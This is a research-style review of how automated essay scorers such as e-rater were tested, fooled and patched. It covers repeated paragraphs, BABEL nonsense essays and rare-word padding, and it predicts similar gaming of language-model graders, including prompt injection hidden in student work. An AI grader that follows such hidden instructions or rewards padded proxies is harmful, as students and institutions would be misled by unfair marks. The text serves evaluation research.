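# What automated essay scoring research predicts about language models grading humans

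## How machines score essays and how their scores are checked

Automated essay scoring is the use of a computer program to give an essay the score a trained human reader would give it. Ellis Page, an education researcher at the University of Connecticut, started the earliest known project in December 1964. Testing companies later took up the idea, mostly to save time and money. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that runs large admissions tests, has used its own scorer, e-rater, since 1999. According to ETS, more than 655,000 people took the GRE, its test for entry to graduate school, in 2012. Each person wrote two essays, for a total of over 1.3 million essays to mark.

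In the 2020s, people began using large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to grade school essays, coursework, code and job applications. Most of these models have no special training for grading, but anyone can paste in an essay and ask for a mark. Researchers have spent about sixty years recording how older scoring programs can be tricked, where their scores differ from those of expert readers, and which groups of writers they score too high or too low. If language models share these weaknesses, that record should predict their mistakes.

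### From marked essays to a formula

Automated essay scorers built before general-purpose language models rely on a batch of essays that people have already marked. The program measures features of each essay that a computer can count, and a statistical procedure finds the combination of those features that comes closest to the human marks. The program then uses that combination to score unmarked essays.

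*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, a 1967 paper by Page, describes these steps in Project Essay Grade. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Page's team chose 30 measures that a computer could count and that they guessed might correlate with the teachers' judgments. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and an IBM 7040 did the counting. The team then set a weight for each measure using multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of measurements that best predicts an outcome.

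Page coined two words to distinguish what the teachers cared about from what the computer counted. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality of the writing, such as aptness of word choice. A "prox", now usually called a proxy, is something measurable that stands in for it, such as the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones. Some of Page's proxies look more sensible than others. Average word length had a correlation of 0.51 with the teachers' judgments, and the number of commas 0.34. The number of apostrophes correlated with low marks (−0.23) about as strongly as the number of spelling errors did (−0.21), presumably because contractions sound informal.

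Together, the 30 proxies correlated at 0.71 with the teachers' pooled judgment. Page also fitted the weights on 138 essays and applied them to 138 essays by other students. He printed the correlations between five judges, one of them the program, in a table headed "Which One is the Computer?" All ten correlations lay between 0.44 and 0.61. The program largely ignored word order, as Page acknowledged, so someone could have shuffled an essay's sentences and got nearly the same score.

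This did not trouble Page, who wanted to reproduce the scores human raters gave, not how they arrived at them. Blood's literature review *Automated Essay Scoring*, written more than forty years later, found that many automated scorers still worked that way. When Page tried a newer version of his program on 1,314 essays from a teacher-licensing test, he used 1,014 of them to tune it, Education Week (1995) reported. The article gave length as an example of a useful proxy, since human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. The regression can use length without explaining that tendency, as long as the tendency continues.

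### What e-rater measures

The first version of e-rater had more than 60 features, and a regression selected the most predictive ones for each set of essays. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) described a redesign with ten features, each recognisably related to writing.

| Quality | What e-rater V.2 measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Errors or stylistic faults of each kind, relative to the length of the essay |
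| Organisation | How far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph plan: an introduction, three main points with support, a conclusion |
| Development | The average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are, from a published frequency index |
| Word length | The average number of letters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Which score level's earlier essays the wording most resembles, and how closely it resembles the top-scoring ones |

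To find grammatical errors, the program compares pairs of neighbouring words with a large body of edited text and flags pairs that appear much less often than expected. It then adds one to the number of errors, divides by the number of words, and takes the logarithm. Adding one avoids taking the logarithm of zero when an essay has no errors, but Attali and Burstein point out that it also gives the longer of two error-free essays a better value.

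E-rater puts all ten features on a common scale, takes a weighted average, and rescales the result so that its scores have the same mean and spread as those of a single human reader. The rescaling is needed because predictions from a regression vary less than the marks they predict. Without it, weak essays would score too high and strong essays too low, a pattern known as compression. Attali and Burstein add that scores with a smaller spread generally agree better with human scores. A developer who cares only about agreement therefore has a reason not to correct the compression.

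Organisation and development had the most weight, while the two topic features made up 15% of the total on average. Even on a business-school admissions task that asks the candidate to criticise a flawed argument, more than 70% of the weight went to features that ignore content. None of the ten features tests whether a claim is true or a conclusion follows. The 2016 version of e-rater added measures of coherence, overall grammaticality and use of sources, according to *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018).

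### Language models as graders

There are two ways to make a language model grade work. The first is to give it a prompt containing the question, the marking criteria (the rubric) and the student's work, to which it replies with a mark. The prompt may also include a few marked examples. The second is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on work that humans have already marked. Fine-tuning resembles Page's method, except that nobody chooses the features.

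A prompted model differs even more from the older method. Nobody chooses its proxies or sets their weights, and nobody can list them in a table as Page did. It also lacks e-rater's last step, which matches the mean and spread of the scores to those of a human reader, so its scores may be too low overall or too close together. And because the model receives the rubric and the student's work as one stream of text, a student can hide a sentence in the work that looks like an instruction to the grader. This is called prompt injection, and it had no equivalent in e-rater, which took no instructions in words.

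*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results from studies in which language models scored school pupils' short answers to the same ten questions. GPT-type models, which generate text one word at a time, agreed with human markers less on average than models that read a passage in both directions at once, by 0.37 on Hardy's measure of agreement. The best results from prompting alone, with GPT-4 or GPT-4.1, fell well below the baseline that older programs set in 2012. These figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of current graders, because both models are long out of date and the studies covered short answers rather than essays.

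Hardy also found that whether human experts found a question hard to score had no detectable effect on how well the models scored it. Some of the questions that humans found easiest to mark were the hardest for the models. This makes the models harder to supervise, because people can't use their own difficulty with a question to predict where the models will struggle.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers nearly always judge a machine's scores by comparing them with human ones. The simplest measures are the share of essays on which the two agree exactly and the share on which they agree within one point. A useless grader can look good on both. If human readers give 30% of essays a 3, 40% a 4 and 30% a 5, a machine that gives every essay a 4 without looking at it will agree exactly on 40% of essays and within one point on 100%.

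Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that actually occurs with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) gives the usual formula, which simplifies to:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{actual}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

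To find $D_{\text{actual}}$, take the difference between the human's and the machine's score for each essay, square it, and average the squares over all the essays. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is what that average would be if someone randomly shuffled the machine's scores among the essays. Because of the squaring, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

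Shuffling changes nothing for the machine that always gives a 4, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and QWK is 1 − 1 = 0.

The documentation of a program for evaluating automated scorers, RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, gives an equivalent formula based on the averages of the two sets of scores and how they vary. With $M$ for machine scores and $H$ for human scores, and a bar for the mean, it is

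$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(M,H)}{\text{Var}(H)+\text{Var}(M)+(\bar M-\bar H)^2}$$

This version makes it easier to see what lowers the figure: scores that fail to rise and fall with the human ones, a different spread, or a different average. The average also has a measure of its own, the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the machine's mean score minus the human mean, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores:

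$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar M-\bar H}{\sigma_H}$$

Researchers call a grader severe when it marks everything lower than other graders do, and a negative SMD is a sign of this. The next table shows all four measures for the example essays, with two more imaginary machines. One subtracts a point from every human mark. The other moves each human mark halfway to the middle, so a 3 becomes 3.5 and a 5 becomes 4.5.

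| Machine's rule | Exact agreement | Within one point | SMD | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every essay gets a 4 | 40% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Human mark minus one | 0% | 100% | −1.29 | 0.55 |
| Halfway to the middle | 40% | 100% | 0 | 0.80 |

The first machine has a perfect SMD even though its scores are unrelated to the quality of the essays. The third has a high QWK and a perfect SMD, but it scores every weak essay half a point too high and every strong essay half a point too low. QWK can also be misleadingly high or low when most marks are close together. For that reason, *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports agreement within one point alongside QWK, but all three machines here would have perfect agreement by that measure.

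### What counts as good enough

In 2012 Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed guidelines for machine scores that complement human scores in high-stakes tests. All three worked at ETS. Their numbers became rules of thumb, which ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) and Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, both restate:

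- Two human readers should agree with each other at 0.70 or better.
- The QWK between machine and human should also be at least 0.70.
- That QWK should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans.
- The SMD should be smaller than 0.15, or 0.10 on a stricter reading. Testers commonly apply the same limits to each group of test-takers separately.

Casabianca and colleagues explain that the standard is 0.70 because at this level the machine accounts for roughly half of the variance in the scores (0.7 squared is 0.49). Researchers still use the framework. For example, *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) takes its standards for agreement from it.

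These standards are low for a grader that works alone. The halfway machine passes on both QWK and SMD. Casabianca and colleagues found a real test item with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 whose automated scores still predicted the "true score" poorly. The true score is the average mark an essay would get from a great many human readers. Using the automated scores to predict it reduced the error by only a quarter, compared with giving everyone the same average score.

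ETS holds that no single threshold suits every test, and that the threshold should be higher when the stakes are higher and when more depends on the machine's score. It adds that opaque models, such as deep neural networks, provide less direct evidence of what they measure, so the case for using them rests more on agreement with humans. Language models are deep neural networks, so the argument for trusting them as graders relies most heavily on this agreement, which the halfway machine can also achieve.

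Human marks are an imperfect standard too. Blood describes a study of three raters of Japanese writing, all native speakers who taught at the same university. Their marks correlated highly, but the raters differed in severity, most of all on very strong and very weak candidates. Attali and Burstein note that a reader's own consistency limits how closely any other score can match that reader's marks.

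### Three objections to machine scoring

Page and Petersen (1995), in *The Computer Moves into Essay Grading*, sorted the criticisms of machine scoring into three, which Attali and Burstein summarise.

Humanistic critics object that a computer will never understand or appreciate an essay as a person does, so its judgment should be disregarded. The National Council of Teachers of English opened a statement against machine scoring by quoting a student who said the computer could not measure "accuracy, reasoning, adequacy of evidence, good sense" and much else (NCTE, 2013). Page had tried to answer such critics in the 1960s, using creativity as the test case. Groups of eight English teachers rated 256 essays on five traits, and Page used the same 30 proxies to predict each trait. After a correction for the teachers' inconsistency, the correlation was 0.78 for creativity and only 0.69 for mechanics.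 Page took this as a success, but counting commas and long words does not detect creativity. The result could just as well mean that pupils whom teachers find creative also tend to use commas and long words.

The defensive objection is that the computer succeeds only when writers act in good faith, so a playful or hostile student could fool it. As of 2006, Attali and Burstein knew of one published study that had addressed this directly, a 2001 challenge that invited people to trick e-rater. High-stakes tests handled the problem by keeping a human in the process. For example, the business-school admissions test used e-rater as a second rater alongside a person.

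A construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure, such as skill in argument. The construct objection is that the proxies are not what matters in an essay. High agreement with human marks cannot settle this. Attali and Burstein concede this, noting that essay length alone agrees with human scores almost as well as humans agree with each other, and that a scorer based on length would clearly not be valid.

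Attali and Burstein offered better evidence from nearly 2,000 school students who had each written two essays. They compared e-rater's score on one essay with a human's score on the other and corrected for the inconsistency of both. The correlation was 0.97, which they took as a sign that e-rater and human readers measure almost the same thing. This strongly supports using e-rater to rank ordinary pupils who write in good faith, but it is a weaker answer to the construct objection. Attali and Burstein cite a 1979 study in which a multiple-choice test correlated 0.90 with writing tasks on the same kind of calculation, and a student can do well on a multiple-choice test without composing a sentence. People who are good at one part of writing are usually good at the others, so a measure of one part will rank most of them correctly. It will misrank people whose abilities are uneven and people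 who have learned what it measures.

### Three predictions for language models

Unlike the humanistic objection, the other two objections imply results that an experiment could check. Together with the record of the older scorers, they lead to three predictions about language models that grade humans.

Gaming means writing to raise the score without improving the work. The gaming prediction is that people can target whatever proxies a language model relies on, and that each repair will stop only the trick that prompted it. Cahill and colleagues, who built one such repair for e-rater, call the cycle of trick and countermeasure "a common pattern". The prediction would be wrong if padding, showy vocabulary, nonsense and hidden instructions all failed to change a model's scores, or if a defence against one of them also stopped tricks its developers had never tried. Showing that a model resists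 the tricks that worked on e-rater would not disprove the prediction, because the model may well rely on different proxies.

The divergence prediction is that models that agree well with experts on average will still disagree with them systematically. A model might use too narrow a range of scores, score too harshly, or reward fluent prose where an expert looks for evidence. To refute the prediction for a given model, a study would have to show that its scores are neither too high nor too low on average at each level of quality, and that it differs from experts on argument or evidence no more than experts differ from each other. A model with poor average agreement is a bad grader, but it neither confirms nor refutes the prediction, which only covers models with good average agreement.

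Research on automated essay scoring predicts that errors will differ between groups of writers whose prose has different features, with some groups scored too high and others too low. Attali found that candidates from Asia who took the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, scored higher than other candidates on e-rater's organisation feature and lower on grammar, usage and mechanics. A scorer will therefore favour them if it gives more weight to organisation and mark them down if it gives more weight to grammar. Such errors can cancel out completely in an overall average. If a machine scores half of the writers 0.2 standard deviations too high and the other half 0.2 too low, its overall SMD is zero even though both halves are outside the limit.

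It would count against the subgroup prediction if machine and human scores differed by less than about 0.10 standard deviations for every group, in samples large enough to show a bigger gap. It would also count against it if machines marked down every minority group relative to the majority, compared with human scorers, because that would suggest a general prejudice rather than a mismatch between proxies and styles of writing. A model that gives the same text different marks under different names is also biased, but the older essay-scoring research could not have predicted this, because none of e-rater's features depends on who the writer is.

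## Essays written to fool e-rater, 2001 to 2018

The gaming prediction comes mainly from attempts to trick e-rater, and ETS organised the earliest published one itself. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited experts in writing or language to submit essays that the program would score wrongly. ETS wanted to learn how e-rater could fail before using it on the GRE, which it began to do in 2008.

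### ETS invites people to trick its program

The researchers told the writers how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for. Each writer received two questions from the GRE writing test, which has issue tasks and argument tasks. An issue task states an opinion and asks for a reasoned response. An argument task presents a short argument and asks the candidate to assess its logic, whether or not they agree with its conclusion. For each question, the researchers asked for one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, with the writer's reasons for expecting each result.

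Twenty-seven people, including undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing tests, submitted 63 essays. Two trained readers scored every essay on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6, without knowing whether its writer was trying to raise or lower the score. The results appear in a short version of the study in ETS's compendium of GRE research. The last row of the table comes from *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (2000), a study by the same five researchers of essays whose writers were not trying to fool e-rater.

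| | Two readers | E-rater and a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trick essays: exact agreement | 52% | 34% |
| Trick essays: within one point | 92% | 65% |
| Trick essays: correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |
| Good-faith essays: within one point | 99% | 93% |

The trick essays were harder to mark for the readers as well as for e-rater. Agreement within one point fell by 7 percentage points between the readers, but by 28 between e-rater and the readers. Because the writers were trying to cause disagreement, the 65% agreement doesn't show how accurate e-rater is in an ordinary exam.

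The crudest trick, writing a few paragraphs and repeating them, produced the largest gaps between e-rater's scores and the readers'. It worked whether the writer copied the paragraphs exactly or reworded the first sentence, changed some key words and shuffled the rest. Other writers rambled, missed the point or argued badly, while using on-topic words and complex sentences. According to a summary in NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, some essays took key phrases from the question and agreed with the argument instead of analysing it. E-rater gave some of these a 6, but the readers gave them very low marks.

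The writers were much better at raising scores than at lowering them. They expected e-rater to score 30 of the essays too high, and it did so for 26 (87%), including 20 by at least a full point. They expected it to score 24 essays too low, and it did so for only 10 (42%).

The scoring method explains most of this difference. E-rater adds up features of the text, so a writer can raise the score by supplying more of whatever it counts. Bad logic doesn't lower the score, and at the time repetition didn't either. Getting an undeservedly low score is hard because the essay has to impress readers while lacking those features. Good writers tend to write at length, make few mistakes and use a wide vocabulary, which is why the features predict human marks. NCTE's summary mentions two ways to get a score that is too low, subtle transitions between ideas and frequent literary allusions, and both take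 more skill than repeating a paragraph.

Some of the 26 successes may not have needed a trick. In the 2000 study, e-rater's scores were compressed, which would raise the score of a deliberately bad essay whatever its writer did. But compression should also have helped the writers who were aiming for low scores, so it can't explain why most of them failed.

### Warning flags

Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might fail if a high-stakes test relied on it alone. ETS added warning flags, which it calls advisories. Powers and colleagues (2014) report that later versions of e-rater detect the kind of repetition that worked in 2001 and send those essays to human readers without a machine score. Other flags pick out essays that share very few words with the question. By 2016 there were also flags for essays that restate the question, are too long or too short, or have a structure that the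 program cannot analyse.

Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some of these flags were more consistent than others at detecting essays that e-rater was likely to score differently from a human.

As another safeguard, a person also reads every GRE essay. If that person's score is close to e-rater's, the candidate gets the average of the two. Otherwise, a second person marks the essay and the GRE discards e-rater's score. This stops any trick that a reader would see through at once, but it is weaker against small gains. If padding raises e-rater's score by half a point and the two scores still count as close, the candidate's mark goes up by a quarter of a point.

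### BABEL

Defenders of machine scoring had claimed that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. To test this, Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL) in 2014 with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard. BABEL takes one to three keywords and produces a roughly grammatical but meaningless essay of about 500 words.

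Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, recalls that the team that built BABEL met once a week and finished in four weeks. They based the design largely on the features Attali and Burstein had published for e-rater V.2. BABEL's essays got high scores from e-rater and from the three other scoring programs the team could access. The testing company Pearson had refused Perelman access to its scorer in 2012.

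This sentence comes from a BABEL essay that e-rater gave a 6, the top mark: "Instead of yielding, theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction." The table lists the features of the sentence that a scorer like e-rater can reward.

| What e-rater measures | What the sentence provides |
|---|---|
| Word length | An average of 6.3 letters per word |
| Vocabulary | "Atelier" and "scrofulous", which few candidates use |
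| Grammar and spelling | No misspellings, and a noun, verb or adjective wherever English needs one |
| Sentence variety | An opening phrase, then a "both … and" construction |
| Development | Thirteen more words for the paragraph |

A sensible sentence on the same subject would do worse on several of these measures. "The theatre gives people a reason to leave the house and talk" averages 4.2 letters per word and contains no rare words. E-rater's check for unusual word pairs is unlikely to catch "scrofulous contradiction", because the pair's expected number of appearances is close to zero anyway. "Theatre" was also one of the keywords, so using it makes the essay appear relevant when a flag compares its words with those of the question.

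The regression gives all this a high score because it was fitted to essays written in earnest, in which people who used long, rare words mostly knew what the words meant. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by the size of their libraries, even though interior decorators can buy books by the foot.

ETS would only let Perelman test e-rater if he agreed to let it review anything he published about the results, he writes on his web page *BABEL Generator*. So he paid to use ScoreItNow, a practice site where e-rater marks GRE essays with no human reader. He got scores for 19 pairs of essays, one for each GRE task. The lowest-scoring pair got two 4s and the highest got two 6s. Grouping the 38 scores by length shows a clear pattern:

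| Length of essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 550 words | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 to 910 words | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Over 910 words | 0 | 10 | 15 |

To make the longer essays, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random. Longer essays scored higher even on the same topic. On a question about a national curriculum, the one short essay got a 4 and six essays of over 950 words got 5s and 6s. E-rater rejected another essay on that question, flagging it as too long at 1,071 words, although it had given a 6 to a 998-word nonsense essay on the same subject.

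The site also sent feedback with each score. Top-scoring essays received the comment that the writer "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

### ETS builds a detector

Cahill and colleagues at ETS used BABEL to generate 106,239 essays. These covered 100 real exam questions from five tasks: the two GRE-style tasks, one from a test for trainee teachers and two from a test of English as a foreign language. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5.

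Their explanation is that e-rater uses the value of each feature without considering whether that value is normal. They measured how abnormal BABEL essays were with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two groups have the same distribution of values and 1 when their values do not overlap. When they compared BABEL essays with real ones that had similar e-rater scores, the statistic was 1.00 for rarity of vocabulary on all five tasks. For spelling and other mechanics it was between 0.21 and 0.37, so BABEL essays looked fairly ordinary in that respect.

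This makes them easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones, using e-rater's own features for 165,070 essays, about half of them from BABEL. It then sorted another 41,260 essays without an error. This was a fairly easy test, because the fake essays in both sets came from the same generator and the vocabulary feature alone was enough to separate nearly all of them from real ones.

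The more useful result is that the detector raised few false alarms. When the researchers ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (The abstract gives 76, which is the figure for only one of the five tasks.) One flagged essay refers to "the perusing sectiom", apparently a thesaurus version of "the reading section". Human readers had given all but one of the 90 the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score, so the detector would do almost no harm to honest candidates. Anyone it did flag would get a human reader anyway.

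ETS planned to build the detector into e-rater. On practice sites, where no human is available, the paper suggested giving flagged essays a 0. In 2019, the year after the paper came out, the technology site Motherboard repeated Perelman's experiment, and its BABEL essays scored 4 out of 6. Either the detector was not yet running on the practice site or it missed them. ETS received a patent on the detector in December 2023.

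### What the detector leaves alone

Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem". He had built BABEL to show that e-rater rewards certain features even in meaningless text, not for candidates to use, and no candidate can run it in an exam room. But candidates can supply the same features by hand, for instance by learning lists of long words and padding their sentences with pairs such as "undoubtedly and indubitably". He argued that test-preparation companies already taught such methods, and that the detector would almost certainly miss essays written this way.

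Cahill and colleagues agree with some of this. They write that no student is likely to produce anything as incoherent as a BABEL essay, that essays with only some nonsense in them would be harder to catch, and that BABEL is one kind of gaming among others. But they disagree with Perelman about how much it proves. Perelman concludes that e-rater doesn't measure writing and that tests should stop using it, while ETS sees a gap in what e-rater measures, which better features could fill.

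Perelman is right that the detector leaves e-rater's scoring formula unchanged. If an essay is slightly less strange than BABEL's and escapes the flag, e-rater will still give it credit for every rare word. Perelman also predicted that the detector would miss candidates who pad their essays and use rare words, but neither he nor ETS tested this.

Cahill and colleagues tried a more general approach. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. They then measured each essay's cohesion, or how well its words belong together, by averaging the similarity between the lists for every pair of content words. BABEL essays averaged 0.092 to 0.096, depending on the task, and real essays averaged 0.103 to 0.135. On four of the five tasks, even the most cohesive BABEL essays only matched the least cohesive real ones. On the fifth, in which candidates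 compare two sources, the groups overlapped much more.

A measure like this might detect kinds of nonsense that nobody has thought of yet. It would not detect the repeated paragraphs of 2001, because copying a paragraph does not change how related its words are.

### How much does a rare word help?

ETS had already tested a milder version of the vocabulary trick. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, imagined a candidate who memorises a list of impressive synonyms to use in the exam. They used a program to replace up to 5% of the words, chosen at random, in real GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms. E-rater's score stayed the same for 80 to 90% of the essays.

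Perelman objects that 5% is very little. In a 200-word essay it is ten words, and if each is four letters longer than the word it replaces, the average word length rises by only 0.2 letters. The vocabulary feature may change even less. ETS calls it NWF_MEDIAN, which suggests that it ranks the essay's words by rarity and takes the middle one. Replacing one word in twenty hardly changes that median. BABEL changes it much more because it uses rare words wherever it can.

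Still, 5% may be realistic for someone trying to remember a list under time pressure. The experiment is decent evidence that a few fancy synonyms won't raise a candidate's score much. Neither it nor the BABEL experiments cover a candidate who writes in an inflated style throughout and also pads the essay.

The design of the experiment has uses beyond rare words. In the same year, Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a general way to measure how easily people can game a scorer. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, a patent that ETS applied for in 2014, describe the steps. The tester takes a set of real answers and has the program score them. A second program then alters every answer in the way a cheating candidate might, for example by repeating it, and the scorer marks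 the altered versions. The average rise is the measure of susceptibility:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\text{Score}\big(s(R_i)\big) - \text{Score}(R_i)\Big]$$

Here $R_i$ is one of the $N$ original answers and $s(R_i)$ is the same answer after the alteration. If an alteration adds one point to 30 answers out of 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, $\Gamma$ is 0.3. Even if every score that changed in the rare-word experiment had risen by one point, $\Gamma$ would have been only 0.1 to 0.2.

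Higgins and Heilman tested ways to inflate scores from three programs that graded short answers, the best open-source entries in a public competition. They added up to two extra copies of each answer, up to 30 words from the question, and up to 30 academic-sounding words, in every possible combination. One program was much easier to game than the others. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised the average score it gave by more than a point, though each question was worth only two or three. Repetition alone added only 0.18 points, so a tester who tried nothing else would have thought the program fairly safe.

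The researchers concluded that nobody can tell from a scorer's design how easily it can be fooled, so someone has to test it. Testing takes little work because the method requires no new essays or human marks, but it only covers tricks the tester thinks of. A test that used only the three alterations from 2014 would not have included anything like BABEL.

### Repairs and untried tricks

Cahill and colleagues ran their BABEL essays through the 2014 version of e-rater, which already had flags for repetition, irrelevance and odd structure. This directly tested whether the flags would catch tricks that their developers had not tried, and none of the essays triggered one. For warning flags, this result supports the claim that a repair stops only the trick that prompted it.

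General improvements to the scoring did slightly better. ETS expected the 2016 version's new measures, such as coherence, to make scores more accurate overall, and they also lowered the scores of many BABEL essays. Perelman notes that the scores on both GRE-style tasks were now a mixture of 3s and 4s. But about three-quarters of the essays still got a 5 on the trainee teachers' task, and nearly all did on the task of comparing two sources.

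Adding a new feature to a weighted sum has a limited effect, because an essay that loses points for coherence can regain them through vocabulary. A human reader will not give an essay that makes no sense a 4 because it uses long words. The coherence feature also measured coherence poorly in some cases. On the GRE-style argument task, its values for BABEL essays and real essays largely overlapped, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.22.

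Later work on other scorers found an even simpler weakness. *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) took real short answers and shuffled their words at random. In the worst case, a scoring program accepted 60% of the shuffled answers. Page's program had the same weakness and Cahill co-wrote the 2020 study, so the problem was already known, but repairing one scorer does not repair the others.

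Human readers were the only defence in this history that did not depend on anyone anticipating the trick. In a real GRE, a reader would have given a BABEL essay a very low mark, and the disagreement with e-rater would have brought in a second reader. Essays written by language models are harder to stop this way because they make sense to human readers. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found that e-rater has limitations in scoring such essays and recommended new features that capture deeper thinking.

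## The 2012 competition that found machines as accurate as human graders

Most people who take a writing test aren't trying to fool the scorer. The usual argument for scoring their essays by machine is that machines agree with human readers. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2012 comparison, which Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, presented that April at a conference of testing specialists. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation paid for the comparison as part of a competition called the Automated Student Assessment Prize.

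Nine companies took part, including ETS, Pearson and McGraw-Hill. According to a University of Akron press release, they accounted for more than 97% of the market. A separate contest with $100,000 in prizes was open to anyone.

Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, a paper that first came out in 2013, describes the material. Six American states supplied 22,029 pieces of writing by school pupils, in eight sets. Human readers had already marked all of them. The companies received 60% of the pieces with their marks, to train their programs. Shermis and Hamner then tested the programs on 4,343 others. The programs had to match a reference score, which the states had made from the marks of two readers in several different ways:

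| Set | What the pupils wrote | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essay, over 360 words on average | Sum of the two readers' marks |
| 2 | Argumentative essay, over 360 words on average, with separate marks for content and style (2A) and for grammar and spelling (2B) | First reader's mark |
| 3 and 4 | Paragraph analysing a literary text | Higher of the two marks |
| 5 and 6 | Paragraph testing reading comprehension | Higher of the two marks |
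| 7 | Short piece, marked for writing | Sum of the two readers' marks |
| 8 | Essay, over 360 words on average | Sum of the two readers' marks, with a third reader settling some cases |

The next table shows how well the two readers agreed with each other and how well the median machine agreed with the reference score. QWK counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Set | Exact agreement: readers | Exact agreement: machine | QWK: readers | QWK: machine |
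|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2A | 76% | 68% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2B | 73% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 76% | 65% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 59% | 68% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 63% | 64% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 28% | 12% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 29% | 16% | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The median machine is ahead in five of the nine rows on QWK, but in only two on exact agreement. Shermis and Hamner concluded that machines could produce scores similar to human ones. The university went further in its press release, claiming "virtually identical levels of accuracy" and adding that the software was sometimes more reliable. In the same release, Shermis said the technology worked well for about 95% of all writing, though not for very creative kinds such as haiku.

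The claim mattered because 45 states were revising their tests at the time. The two groups of states writing new shared exams both supported the competition and hoped to use machines to mark essays.

### Were they essays?

Perelman's first complaint is that many of the tasks did not test writing. In five of the eight sets, the average answer was between 99 and 173 words long. The marking criteria for sets 3 to 6, which made up over half of the test papers, covered only how well the pupil had understood a text. In set 6, for example, pupils had to describe the obstacles that the builders of the Empire State Building faced in letting airships dock there. The scoring notes listed eight, including flammable gases and violent winds. Perelman was fairly confident that he could write a program to mark such answers by looking for key words, even though he had last taken a programming class in 1967.

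The results support this complaint. Sets 5 and 6, the two reading tests, are the only ones where the median machine had higher exact agreement than the human readers.

Perelman also objects that someone had removed all the paragraph breaks before the companies received the texts, so no program could assess how a pupil had organised paragraphs. This would have made the programs' task harder, so it can't have inflated their results. But it makes those results odder as evidence about writing, because on set 1 the programs came close to the readers' marks without any information about where paragraphs began.

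### Were the machines and the readers compared fairly?

Shermis and Hamner compared each human reader's scores with the other reader's, but each machine's scores with the reference score. Perelman argues that this favoured the machines, especially in sets 3 to 6, where the reference score was the higher of the two readers' marks. He imagines a company testing two applicants for a job as a reader. It compares the first applicant's marks with those of one existing reader. It tells the second that it will compare their marks with the higher of two readers' marks, so the second applicant rounds up when in doubt and gets the job.

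The programs could learn to round up in the same way, because their training essays were labeled with the higher scores. On set 3, the two readers' average scores were 1.79 and 1.73, and the average reference score was 1.90. The programs' averages ranged from 1.84 to 1.95.

According to Perelman (2017), in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, Shermis later disputed how much this matters. It can't explain the machines' lead on sets 1, 7 and 8, where the reference score was a sum. But a sum of two marks is also an easier target than a single mark, because the readers' chance errors partly cancel out. If two readers' marks correlate at $r$, a third reader who is just as consistent should correlate with their total at

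$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}$$

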